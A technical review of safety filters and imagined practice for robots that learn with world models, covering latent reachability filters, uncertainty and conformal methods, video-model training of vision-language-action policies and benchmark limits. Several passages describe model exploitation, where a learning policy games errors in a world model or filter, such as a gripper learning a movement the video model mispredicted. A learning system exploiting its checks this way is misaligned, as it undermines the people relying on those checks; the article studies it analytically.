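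The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the classic bag it intervened too late. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the new bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but the transition model had never learned how they move. This explanation is plausible, and it is worrying because it would mean that a scene can look familiar while the predicted motion is wrong.

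Errors in the world model, the classifier and $V$ leave the filter without a formal guarantee. Even a perfectly computed $V$ would show only that the robot can avoid failure in the world model. The filter can protect only against outcomes the model can predict, which is why the training data had to include spills.

### What a filter does to the training data

A good safety filter creates a problem for a robot that continues to learn, because it keeps failures out of the new data. After about 14 hours without an accident, the UR5's replay buffer would contain no examples of accidents.

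Seo and colleagues measured how much examples of unsafe states matter to a filter on the simulated car. They began with 1,000 expert trajectories that never entered an unsafe state and added varying numbers of random ones, some of which did. With no random trajectories, the basic latent filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states) of 0.50, no better than guessing. This rose to between 0.75 and 0.84 with 10 to 100 random trajectories, and to 0.97 with 500. A robot that retrains its filter only on recent data could therefore gradually lose the ability to recognise danger. Engineers can avoid this by keeping old failures permanently in the training data.

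When a filter overrides the policy, the world model must learn from the action the robot carried out, rather than the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes moving left, towards someone's hand, and the filter stops the arm. If the log pairs the proposed action with a gripper that stayed still, a world model trained on it learns that moving left near a hand has no effect. A filter that relied on this model would predict no collision and let the next such command through.

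The policy needs to learn from the actions it proposed, even when the filter replaced them. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to pursue reward and a recovery policy that takes over when the estimated risk of a violation is too high. If the task policy learned only from executed actions, it would never learn what happens when it proposes a dangerous one, and might keep proposing it. *Recovery RL* therefore relabels the task policy's data with the proposed action. This is accurate because the filter is part of the task policy's environment. If the filter replaces "move left" with "stand still", then proposing to move left does lead to standing still. The risk estimate and the recovery policy still learn from the executed actions. A robot with a world model and a filter therefore needs to log both the proposed and the executed action.

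Recovery RL also addresses the shortage of failures by training its risk estimate and recovery policy on recorded violations before the task policy starts. People can stage these violations under supervision. On a physical da Vinci research robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. In six simulated tasks, it was 2 to 20 times as high. The filter made learning safer in these tests but did not prevent every violation.

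However, relabelling may not teach the policy to stop proposing dangerous actions if their replacements earn a decent reward. The policy may then behave badly as soon as someone removes the filter. *CBF-RL* addresses this by filtering actions during training and rewarding the policy for safe proposals. A reward alone would not prevent unsafe actions during training, and its effect depends heavily on how much weight engineers give it. A humanoid trained with both the filter and the reward learned to climb stairs, and its policy stayed safe without the filter. Removing the filter saves computation but gives up its protection in situations that did not come up in training.

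Goodall and Belardinelli go further by proving safety guarantees for a shield that works during training. Their method, RECREG, learns a backup policy and allows an action only if the risk of ever breaking the rule afterwards is below a limit for that step. The limits must not add up to more than the total permitted risk. For example, a total of 1% split evenly over 1,000 steps gives each step 0.001%. If the transition probabilities are known, the guarantee holds from the first episode, provided the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. If the robot has to estimate the probabilities from data, the guarantee becomes statistical. A version based on DreamerV3 reliably reduced violations, but its guarantee assumes that the world model is correctly calibrated.

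### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A latent filter can be dangerously wrong where it has little data. Seo and colleagues show this with a world model trained on driving data in which the car never entered a forbidden zone. When the imagined car entered the zone, the model moved it instantly to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such rollouts learns to treat driving into the zone as safe. The jump resembles the drift towards familiar states described in *Biased Dreams*.

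Their method, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar situations to the definition of failure:

$$\tilde l(z,u) = \min\big(l(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big)$$

The margin becomes negative if the classifier detects a failure or if the model uncertainty $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$; $\kappa$ is only a scaling factor. The rest of the reachability analysis stays the same, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot can no longer return to familiar ones.

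For $u$, the researchers train an ensemble of small networks alongside the world model. Each network predicts a probability distribution $p_k$ for the next latent state, and the uncertainty is

$$u = \mathcal{H}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \mathcal{H}(p_k),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, as for a bouncing ball, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. If each makes a narrow prediction in a different place, $u$ is large. The score judges the current state and action together. Judging only the predicted state would miss the jump out of the forbidden zone, since the car ends up somewhere familiar.

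The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to control how often a prediction or test is wrong. For a tower of Jenga blocks, the researchers set aside 30 recorded trajectories. For each one, they found the uncertainty that 90% of its steps stayed below, and they used the 28th smallest of these 30 values as the threshold. For a new trajectory of the same kind, there is then at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps pass as familiar. This limits false alarms, but not how many real dangers the filter misses. On the simulated car, raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

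When the car's training data contained no failures, UNISafe raised the filter's balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.84. With 500 random trajectories it made no difference, so it helps most when the data contains few failures.

In a simulated manipulation task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top block stayed on the bottom one. The results come from 1,000 random starting positions:

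| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Basic latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a simpler disagreement measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The simpler measure does not separate ignorance from randomness. It prevented slightly more failures, but the arm often didn't finish its task. The standard version is the better compromise, although one in five attempts still failed.

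On a physical Franka arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. With the basic latent filter, 82% still ended in failure, compared with 8% with UNISafe. They had given the basic filter a higher switching threshold to make the comparison fair. But every replay was a known failure, so the test does not measure how often UNISafe interrupts safe work. In a separate demonstration, a human operator could tilt and pull blocks freely, and the filter intervened when the tower was at risk.

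An extended version stops the robot and requests help if even the safe action's uncertainty is above the threshold. It kept working when the target block changed colour and stopped when the scene looked very different. Stopping is a sensible last resort for an arm fixed to a table.

Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe does not guarantee zero failures. It assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state, and it can still rely on a wrong prediction if the situation is classified as familiar.

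### Widening the margin after an error

Such a mistake can lead to a collision, as it did with the slippery car described earlier. The networks in the ensemble still made similar predictions, so UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car hit the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal tested a second adaptive filter, ACoFi, on the same car. ACoFi becomes more cautious when $V$ differs from its training target. This difference stayed at zero for several steps after the car began to slide, because $V$ and its target both came from the same wrong model.

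Their own method compares the model with the sensors instead. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It encodes the new observation as a latent state $z_t$ and measures the distance $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ from the state the model had predicted.
2. It adds $e_t$ to a list of past errors and uses the list to choose a radius $q_{t+1}$.
3. It predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ for the action that the task policy proposes.
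4. It searches for the lowest $V$ within that radius of the prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})} V(z)$$

5. It applies the usual switching rule with $\bar V$ in place of $V$.

The radius grows with the model's prediction error, so the filter hardly changes when predictions have been good and guards against the worst outcome within a larger region when they have been poor. The radius is capped at $q_{\max}$, which comes from held-out trajectories, because a very large region would include latent states that don't correspond to anything physical.

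The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that keeps adjusting as data arrive. The aim is for the error to exceed the radius in only a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. The radius is roughly the value that a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors stayed below, and after each step

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded $q_t$ and 0 otherwise. With the settings used on the arms, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

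The filter responds more slowly to a sudden change after a long period of accurate predictions. Suppose $\alpha_t$ is 0.2, the list contains ten small errors, and the model then starts making large ones. The first large error is enough to widen the radius. If the list contains 100 small errors instead, the radius widens only after the fourth large error. At 15 steps a second, the fourth comes a fifth of a second after the first, and an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres in that time.

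On the slippery road, the car met the change after about ten steps. The error rose sharply, and the filter steered away in time.

The method comes with a theorem, but it concerns prediction errors and not accidents. With probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps whose error exceeds the capped radius is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda},$$

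where $T$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are the tolerances used to set the cap. In the hardware experiments both were 0.25. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the theorem then says that, with 75% probability, the error stays within the radius in at least 44% of steps. The theorem also assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, and the filter can break this assumption itself if they contained no recovery movements.

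### The vase and the tomato

Cao and Bansal compared the filters on a simulated Franka arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of them failures. In the first test, the model had only the errors left over from ordinary training. Their method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. In one example, the basic latent filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far, while theirs intervened early enough to save it.

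The researchers then made the model worse on purpose. In some runs each prediction covered 0.2 or 0.05 seconds instead of the intended 0.1. In others the model received camera images up to four steps old. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these conditions, but the arm often stalled because the filter kept classifying its state as unfamiliar and switching to the safe policy. The new method had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the basic filter and ACoFi.

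Which result is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a person were at risk instead of a vase, UNISafe's stalls would be worth accepting. But when a robot has to get work done, operators may be tempted to turn off a filter that constantly stalls it. The new method also left more tasks unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned how to continue after an interruption. All the filters used the same switching threshold, which may have suited some better than others.

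In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 throws that had originally succeeded and 20 that had failed, in each of three conditions and with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. They counted how many failed throws each filter rescued and how many successful ones it preserved.

| Condition | Failed throws rescued |
|---|---|
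| Same kind of throw as in training | Many, with every filter |
| Sudden, forceful throw | Many with the new method and UNISafe, few with the basic filter and ACoFi |
| Images ten steps old (0.67 seconds) | Many with the new method, at most half as many with any other |

UNISafe handled the forceful throw well because the action itself was unfamiliar. It did worse with old images, probably because each image looked normal on its own. The prediction error was high throughout because the images no longer matched the arm's movements. This is good evidence that prediction error reveals problems that disagreement misses. The size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 failed throws per condition.

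Replays also favour filters that interrupt often. The recorded actions continue whatever the filter does, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in simulation, where the policy responded to each new state.

The new method's main weakness is that it can react only after a prediction has gone wrong. That is soon enough when a car starts to slide while still some distance from an obstacle. It is too late when the first wrong prediction is that the robot's grasp on a glass will hold, because the glass is already falling. UNISafe can refuse an unfamiliar action before the robot tries it. The two signals could complement each other, although a filter that used both would probably stall even more often.

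The observed error also misses anything the encoder leaves out. If the latent state omits a hand at the edge of the image, the prediction can match the encoded observation perfectly while the arm moves towards the hand. The search for the worst case uses the same $V$ as before, so it can't find a danger that $V$ never learned.

The extra search also makes the filter slower. On a fast graphics card, each step took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters. That is fast enough for 15 steps a second, where each step can take up to 67 milliseconds, but too slow for the Furuta pendulum, where the limit was 20 milliseconds.

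### Were the filters tested while the policy was learning?

Recovery RL, RECREG and CBF-RL all used a safety filter while the policy learned. Recovery RL did this on a physical robot, but it estimates risk with a value function learned directly from experience, so it doesn't depend on a world model's predictions. RECREG's DreamerV3 version checks actions with a world model during learning, but only in software benchmarks.

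Nobody tested the basic latent filter, UNISafe or Cao and Bansal's method on a policy that was still learning. The proposed actions came from finished policies, human operators or recorded trajectories, and the world model and $V$ stayed fixed.

A learning policy would be a harder test because it can discover the filter's mistakes. If a filter wrongly allows one dangerous action in 100, it will let through about 1% of the dangerous actions proposed by a fixed policy that doesn't favour the wrongly allowed ones. But if one of those wrongly allowed actions is a shortcut that earns more reward, a learning policy will learn to propose it every time. This is another case of model exploitation, in which the policy exploits errors in the filter's $V$.

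Updating the world model can also make the safety filter unreliable, because $V$ and the failure classifier take latent states as input, and further training of the encoder can change what those states mean. Engineers would then have to retrain both and recalibrate the thresholds before the robot moves again. Freezing the encoder, as Levy and colleagues did, would avoid this but would not fix its blind spots.

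## Does training in imagination remove the danger?

A policy can't hurt anyone while it practises in a world model instead of on the robot. Engineers can wait until it has finished learning before moving it to the robot, so they don't have to filter the actions of a policy that is still changing. This is now a common way to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs), which first learn by copying demonstrations and then need practice recovering from their own mistakes. But the robot still has to move before and after this practice, and it can do damage then.

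### Practising in generated video

The practice environment is usually a video generator that takes the robot's actions as input. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, trained a VLA for a Franka arm in this way:

1. The software takes a real image from the start of a recorded attempt.
2. The VLA proposes 24 actions, each consisting of a gripper position and a command to open or close it.
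3. The video model generates the frames that should follow, and a small network attached to it estimates whether the task has succeeded.
4. The VLA proposes its next actions from the generated frames, and so on until the attempt ends, typically after about 220 frames.
5. After a group of eight attempts, the software updates the VLA.

The update uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

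$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. GRPO needs no value function, so it avoids the divergence that bootstrapping can cause, but it depends entirely on the scores being right.

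Suppose a VLA succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the model judges 90% of successes and 90% of failures correctly. The model then rewards 26% of all attempts, made up of 18% that succeeded and 8% that failed. Almost a third of the rewarded attempts are therefore failures, even before the policy starts to favour failures that look like successes.

*WMPO* (2025) also trains a VLA entirely inside a learned world model. The world model generates full images because the researchers consider rollouts in a compact latent space too abstract for VLA training.

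World action models predict the future and the robot's actions together, whereas an action-conditioned model predicts the results of actions chosen by something else. In *World Pilot* (2026), a world action model receives the camera image and the instruction, then produces a rough movement and a latent prediction of how the scene will change. A VLA uses both to choose the final action. This may give the VLA useful guidance, but the VLA can't practise in such a model as it could in an action-conditioned one, because the model predicts the result of its own proposed movement, not the VLA's.

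### When the model imagines success

Video models often show the gripper picking up an object that it would narrowly miss in reality. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to training data that is mostly successes, so they also collected attempts that almost succeeded. They pretrained the video model on 35,000 simulated trajectories from 23 tasks, then fine-tuned it for each new task on roughly 50 successes and 50 near-successes. On the real arm, these examples came from a human operator and from the VLA's own attempts.

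In a test, the model generated videos from the starting images and actions of 50 recorded attempts per task. The outcome in the video matched the real one in 90% of attempts to put a cup on a plate and 84% of attempts to push a cube into a dustpan. In an ablation on real data, agreement fell from 90% to 54%, hardly better than guessing, without the near-successes. It fell to 80% without the scoring network, so learning to recognise success also seems to have improved the video.

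The VLA then practised in this video model, and the researchers ran the trained VLA on the real arm. They added its successes and failures on the arm to the data, retrained the video model and trained the VLA again from its original starting point.

| Policy | Cup onto plate | Cube into dustpan |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| After the first round | 11 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
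| After the second round | 15 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

In the first round, the VLA learned to move the gripper in front of the cube because the video model predicted the consequences of that movement inaccurately. This is model exploitation on a physical robot, and the new recordings corrected it. The total improvement over both rounds is convincing, but the second round's share could be due to chance, although the success rate rose on both tasks.

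The correction worked because the robot had made the mistake in reality. A misplaced cube does little harm, but finding a world model's errors this way would be unacceptable if they concerned a person.

Long tasks remain difficult. Liu and colleagues found that the video degrades severely beyond about 300 frames, so they left a set of longer tasks for future work.

### Short rollouts and recorded data

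Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, avoid long videos by judging an action before the task is finished. Their world model consists of two separate networks. One generates 25 frames from each of three cameras, which cover the next 1.7 seconds. The other looks at a frame and estimates the value $V$, a measure of progress towards completing the task. The advantage of a sequence of actions is the average predicted value over those $H$ frames minus the value at the start:

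$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

The value rises if an arm carries a blue brick towards the blue bin and falls if it carries the brick towards the yellow bin. The software sorts these advantages into ten levels and trains the VLA to reproduce each action when given its level. On the robot, the software always gives the VLA the highest level. Bad actions are therefore useful training data too, as long as the model has correctly rated them as bad.

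The value network first learned to estimate how much of an episode had passed. This estimate gives a smooth signal but can miss small errors, so the researchers also trained the network on the outcomes of successful and failed attempts. Without the training on outcomes, the success rate on a brick-sorting task fell from 70% to 35%.

Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded state and continues for at most two sequences, or about 3.3 seconds. The VLA trains on a mixture of these rollouts and recorded data. Yang and colleagues varied the proportions on the brick-sorting task:

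| Share of recorded data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 30% |

The paper attributes the collapse at 10% to forgetting. At 90%, the VLA stays too close to what it already does. With 20 trials per setting, the difference between success rates of 50% and 30% may be due to chance, but the drop to 5% almost certainly isn't. Another ablation separated two benefits of practice. Training without any imagined data gave 35% success. Adding the VLA's new actions in recorded states raised this to 40%, and letting it continue from imagined states raised it to 70%.

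The main test used a robot with two arms, which had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack a backpack, and close a box. All methods started from the same pretrained VLA, called π0.5, and each result comes from 20 trials:

| Training | Bricks | Backpack | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| With human corrections (DAgger) | 15% | 50% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning on the robot (PPO) | 10% | 35% | 10% |
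| Reinforcement learning on the robot (DSRL) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded data scored by the value network (RECAP) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| RISE | 85% | 85% | 95% |

RISE beat the best alternative by 35 percentage points on every task, which is strong evidence that imagined practice can improve a VLA on difficult physical work. (The ablations on bricks reached only 70%, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 85% here.)

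RISE also needed a lot of real data. The researchers had about 3,000 to 3,700 recordings for each task, including more than 500 in which an earlier VLA controlled the robot. Unlike Liu and colleagues, they kept the world model fixed while the VLA practised in it, so it could not learn from new real failures. They acknowledge that the model can still generate physically implausible events in rare situations. Short rollouts and recorded data limit how far the VLA can drift into such situations, but don't stop it from reaching them.

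### SafeDojo

Neither method includes a separate cost for collisions, and neither measured them. *SafeDojo* adds one. The VLA proposes eight actions at a time, and a video model generates the eight frames that follow. A classifier estimates from each generated frame whether the task has succeeded. Another small network, the safety head, uses the current latent state and the proposed actions to estimate the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps.

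SafeDojo calculates the reward of an imagined attempt by averaging the success score over all steps, but it calculates the cost by averaging only the 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose the arm presses against an obstacle for 16 of 240 steps, and the safety head outputs a contact probability of 1 for those steps and 0 for the rest. The cost is then 1, whereas an average over all steps would be about 0.07.

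For each starting image, the software generates 16 attempts and compares their rewards and costs within the group. It then combines the two advantages, with a multiplier $\eta$ as the price of cost:

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{safe}} = \hat{A}_i^r - \eta\,\hat{A}_i^c$$

The multiplier follows the Lagrangian update described earlier, with a budget of 0.2.

The training data for each set of four simulated tasks contained 750 attempts with a collision and 750 without. On held-out imagined data, the safety head scored steps with contact higher than steps without contact in 91 to 97% of comparisons.

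The researchers tested the VLA on SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka arm handles household objects. At Level I, which they used for training, obstacles stand near the target object. At Level II, which the VLA had not trained on, the obstacles are further away but in the arm's path. A safe success is a completed task without a collision. The collision-free rates below are averages of the published results for individual tasks, and they include episodes in which the arm did not complete the task.

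| Method | Safe success, Level I | No collision, Level I | Safe success, Level II | No collision, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 39.0% | 63.9% | 43.4% | 70.6% |
| AEGIS (a safety filter) | 28.5% | 81.5% | 30.5% | 88.5% |
| SafeVLA (model-free, with a cost) | 45.0% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 75.9% |
| WMPO (imagined practice, no cost) | 44.9% | 64.4% | 46.1% | 68.3% |
| SafeDojo | 53.3% | 72.8% | 49.6% | 73.8% |

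SafeDojo had the highest rate of safe success at Level I and tied with SafeVLA at Level II. But it avoided collisions about as often as SafeVLA, and at Level I its lead came mostly from finishing more tasks. The safety filter prevented far more collisions than either, although it also stopped the arm from finishing many tasks. After training with SafeDojo, the arm still hit something in more than a quarter of episodes.

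On the longest tasks at Level I, SafeDojo succeeded safely 34% of the time, the same rate as with demonstrations alone. This could be because errors accumulate over long rollouts, which the researchers list as a limitation.

Meeting the budget in imagination did not make the arm safe either. On the task used for the ablations, the average predicted cost was 0.10, half the budget of 0.2, but the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of simulator episodes. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the budget in the model does not establish that the VLA meets the original constraint when it runs.

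In the same ablations, removing the safety head reduced safe success from 48% to 38%. Safe success also depended heavily on the starting value of the multiplier. It was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. An engineer would need a reliable test environment to choose between these values, because trying them on a robot would create the risk that the method is meant to avoid.

For the physical tests, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real collisions. They gave Franka robots five tasks, such as putting bread into a toaster or stacking blocks with two arms, and placed a box in the way. Each method had ten trials per task:

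| Method | Task completed | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| AEGIS | 9 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| SafeVLA | 20 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| WMPO | 26 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| WoVR (imagined practice, no cost) | 33 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| SafeDojo | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

This is good evidence that a VLA can learn from simulated collisions to avoid a real obstacle. It is also the clearest evidence that imagined practice alone doesn't make a robot safe. Like SafeDojo, WMPO and WoVR optimise a VLA in a world model. They rewarded the VLA for finishing the task, and it got better at that, but on the real robot 17 of WMPO's 26 successes and 22 of WoVR's 33 involved touching the box.

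The figures don't show how often the arm touched the box in trials it failed to complete. Ten trials per task are also too few to establish that collisions are rare, and the researchers advise caution for this reason.

### What "completely safe" leaves out

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for the safety of training in imagination. It describes its method, DROPJ, and several related methods as "completely safe during training", with zero unsafe states, because all training takes place in a learned simulator.

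In DROPJ, a person first plays a racing game inside the world model for about five minutes and deliberately visits unsafe places, such as the grass beside the road. The person then picks the better clip from each of several pairs of short clips from those drives and marks any that are unsafe. These answers train a reward model. A safe clip paired with an unsafe one gets a target preference of 1, whereas a clip that is merely better gets 0.75, so safety influences the reward more. A planner then uses the world model and the reward model to drive in the actual game.

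The safety marks reduced the time the car spent on the grass, but the car also drove more slowly and less far. By contrast, a model-free method that learned by driving in the game spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best performance. The comparison shows how many mistakes a world model can keep out of the real environment. But the "real world" in these experiments was a computer game, so they don't test whether this holds on hardware.

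The claim is true if training means only the stage in which the software updates the reward model and plans inside the world model. That definition leaves out the 600 to 800 recorded drives from which the world model learned. The researchers produced these by playing the actual game, mostly safely but with some deliberate unsafe actions. They say that such data should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, and suggest stopping a vehicle gently against foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. These precautions are sensible, and they are needed because collecting the data still carries some risk.

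The claim also doesn't cover driving after the imagined training. Kazantzidis and colleagues say that earlier methods of this kind can still cause violations in use if the reward model doesn't capture the safety requirements. Safety during learning includes how the robot behaves before and after it practises in imagination.

### Where the risk remains

The first data have to come from somewhere, and the methods tested on robots differ in how much they need:

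| Method | Real data per task | Source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| World-VLA-Loop | About 100 attempts, plus new ones after the first round | A human operator and the VLA's mistakes on the robot |
| RISE | About 3,000 to 3,700 recordings | An earlier VLA's mistakes on the robot |
| SafeDojo | 50 demonstrations | A simulator |

Demonstrations are probably the least risky part, because a person controls the robot. Recording a VLA's own attempts is riskier, but it captures the mistakes that the world model needs to learn about.

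SafeDojo's use of simulated failures is the safest of these options, but it depends on the simulator representing those failures well enough. This is plausible for an arm bumping into a box and would be much harder for a bag of sweets spilling or a hand getting caught. The safety head also learns only whether contact occurs, so it can't distinguish a light touch from a crushing force or detect when the arm passes dangerously close to someone.

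The next risk comes when the updated policy first runs on the robot. Imagined practice can change a policy thousands of times between two real movements, and an earlier physical test is then a poor guide to how the new policy will behave. Liu and colleagues' gripper moved in front of the cube only after a round of practice that had appeared to go well. Repeating the cycle improves the world model, but each new policy is still untested on the robot when it first runs.

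Finally, the robot may meet a hazard that was missing from the world model's training data. Imagined rollouts in these methods start from recorded images. If nobody entered the laboratory during recording, the policy has no recorded situation with a person to practise in, and its success in imagination doesn't show how it would react to one. DROPJ's car coped when either the grass or the road changed colour, but performance fell sharply when both did. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to rely on the colours. Wrong answers from people can also mislead the reward model. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers about unsafe clips, DROPJ's advantage broke down once about 15% of them were wrong.

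### Is it enough to need fewer real trials?

Supporters of imagined practice can reply that it should be compared with learning on the robot, which also involves collecting data, making mistakes and running new policies. SafeDojo's comparison with SafeVLA provides the best figures for this argument. One SafeVLA model went through 4,282 unsafe attempts during training, while SafeDojo used 750 unsafe attempts for an equivalent set of tasks and collected no more while its VLA practised. All of these attempts happened in simulation, but on a robot the difference would amount to thousands of collisions.

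RISE also supports the reply. Using the same recorded data, RECAP reached success rates of 40 to 60%, while RISE reached 85 to 95% without further real-world practice. Training RECAP for another 50,000 steps on that data didn't close the gap. Reinforcement learning on the real robot also performed far worse than RISE, although one such method, DSRL, had only 80 real episodes and might have improved with more.

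Training in imagination replaces much of the robot's physical practice with computation. Pretraining RISE's video model took about seven days on 16 high-end graphics processors, and fine-tuning it for the test tasks took another three days on eight. Most laboratories would probably accept the extra computing in exchange for fewer accidents.

But fewer trials reduce the total danger only if each trial doesn't become much more dangerous. Suppose that learning on a robot takes 5,000 episodes, with an accident in one of every 1,000, so five accidents are expected. Imagined practice might reduce this to 130 real episodes. If each is ten times as risky, because the policy has changed so much since its last test, the expected number of accidents is still only 1.3. The advantage disappears if each episode is about 38 times as risky. That seems unlikely for a well-tested task with a box in the way,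 but none of RISE, World-VLA-Loop and SafeDojo measured the risk of a first run against that of an ordinary step in learning on hardware.

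## How much do the safety results show?

Measuring the risk of a policy's first run would take many first runs, so researchers usually measure something easier. Their papers report at least four different quantities as evidence of safety:

- prediction error, the gap between what the world model predicts and what happens
- violations by the final policy, counted in tests after training
- violations during training, added up over every policy the robot ran while it learned
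- physical harm in operation, meaning injuries and damage once the robot is at work

### Why one good result doesn't guarantee the next

A small prediction error can matter more than a large one. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans seem feasible, which plan looks safest or which action the robot takes. Suppose an arm must stay at least 20 millimetres from a person's hand. An error of 100 millimetres doesn't matter for a plan that passes the hand at 500 millimetres, but an error of 15 millimetres can make a plan that passes at 8 millimetres look acceptable. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the gripper that missed every ball showed. Even perfect predictions won't make a robot avoid a hazard that its designers left out of the cost function.

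A policy that is safe after training may have behaved dangerously during it. SafeVLA's final collision rate, for example, doesn't include its thousands of unsafe attempts in training. A robot can also be safe during training because an operator stops every risky movement, then act unsafely once the operator is gone. Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report unsafe behaviour during training, later violations and reward separately.

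How much harm a robot does in operation also depends on things that a short test leaves out, such as worn parts, failing sensors and later updates. Preventing that harm requires a monitor that detects problems quickly, an intervention that comes in time, and updates that don't bring back old faults. Most of the studies in the survey tested one detector, one switch to a backup controller or one software release.

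Wang and colleagues found no evaluation that measured all five of these together: the accuracy of the internal state, the ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and recovery from a bad update. They cite 163 works but don't claim to have found every relevant one, so such a study may exist. Still, each experiment described so far covers only part of this list, which is consistent with their finding.

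Safety results differ in how directly they test the world model. If a complete robot avoids collisions, the reason may be its world model or a cautious low-level controller. To find out which, researchers need records of what the model predicted and which plans it rejected.

### What the tests count as unsafe

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the benchmark used to test SafeDreamer, assigns a cost when a robot touches a pillar, touches or moves a fragile vase, or enters a hazard zone. Some tasks add moving objects to avoid, and others penalise speed. These costs are scores that don't measure the amount of damage. *AutoCost* (2023) points out that the hazard zones in Safety Gym, the older benchmark that Safety-Gymnasium extends, are not physical objects.

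SafeDreamer combines all the safety requirements into a single constraint, so a robot can make up for hitting a vase by spending less time in a hazard zone. When comparing two agents, Huang and colleagues look first at whether each meets the limit. They consider how quickly the cost settles during training only if both agents meet the limit and earn similar rewards. This suits choosing a finished policy, but it is a poor way to choose a method for learning on hardware.

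SafeLIBERO, the benchmark used for SafeDojo, counts collisions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, set up 32 scenarios with 50 episodes each. An episode is safe only if it has no collisions, but a collision doesn't end it, so the arm can hit an obstacle and still complete the task. *SafeDojo* therefore reports safe success, meaning the task was completed without a collision. It also counts the steps the arm spends in contact, which measures how long contact lasts but not how forceful it is.

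Collision counts can also leave out perception errors. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator in its SafeLIBERO tests. This is a fair way to study control on its own, but the results don't show what happens when a robot fails to notice an obstacle.

Wang and colleagues warn that a cost function based only on collisions may miss excessive force, spills, dropped objects and movements too close to people. For example, an arm could pour hot coffee over someone or swing a knife past their face without colliding with anything. A newer benchmark, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), covers both physical safety and semantic safety, which depends on understanding what objects and instructions mean. The paper acknowledges that a simulation cannot fully capture real contact, hardware delays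 or unpredictable people.

### How much can a clean record rule out?

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to |
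|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

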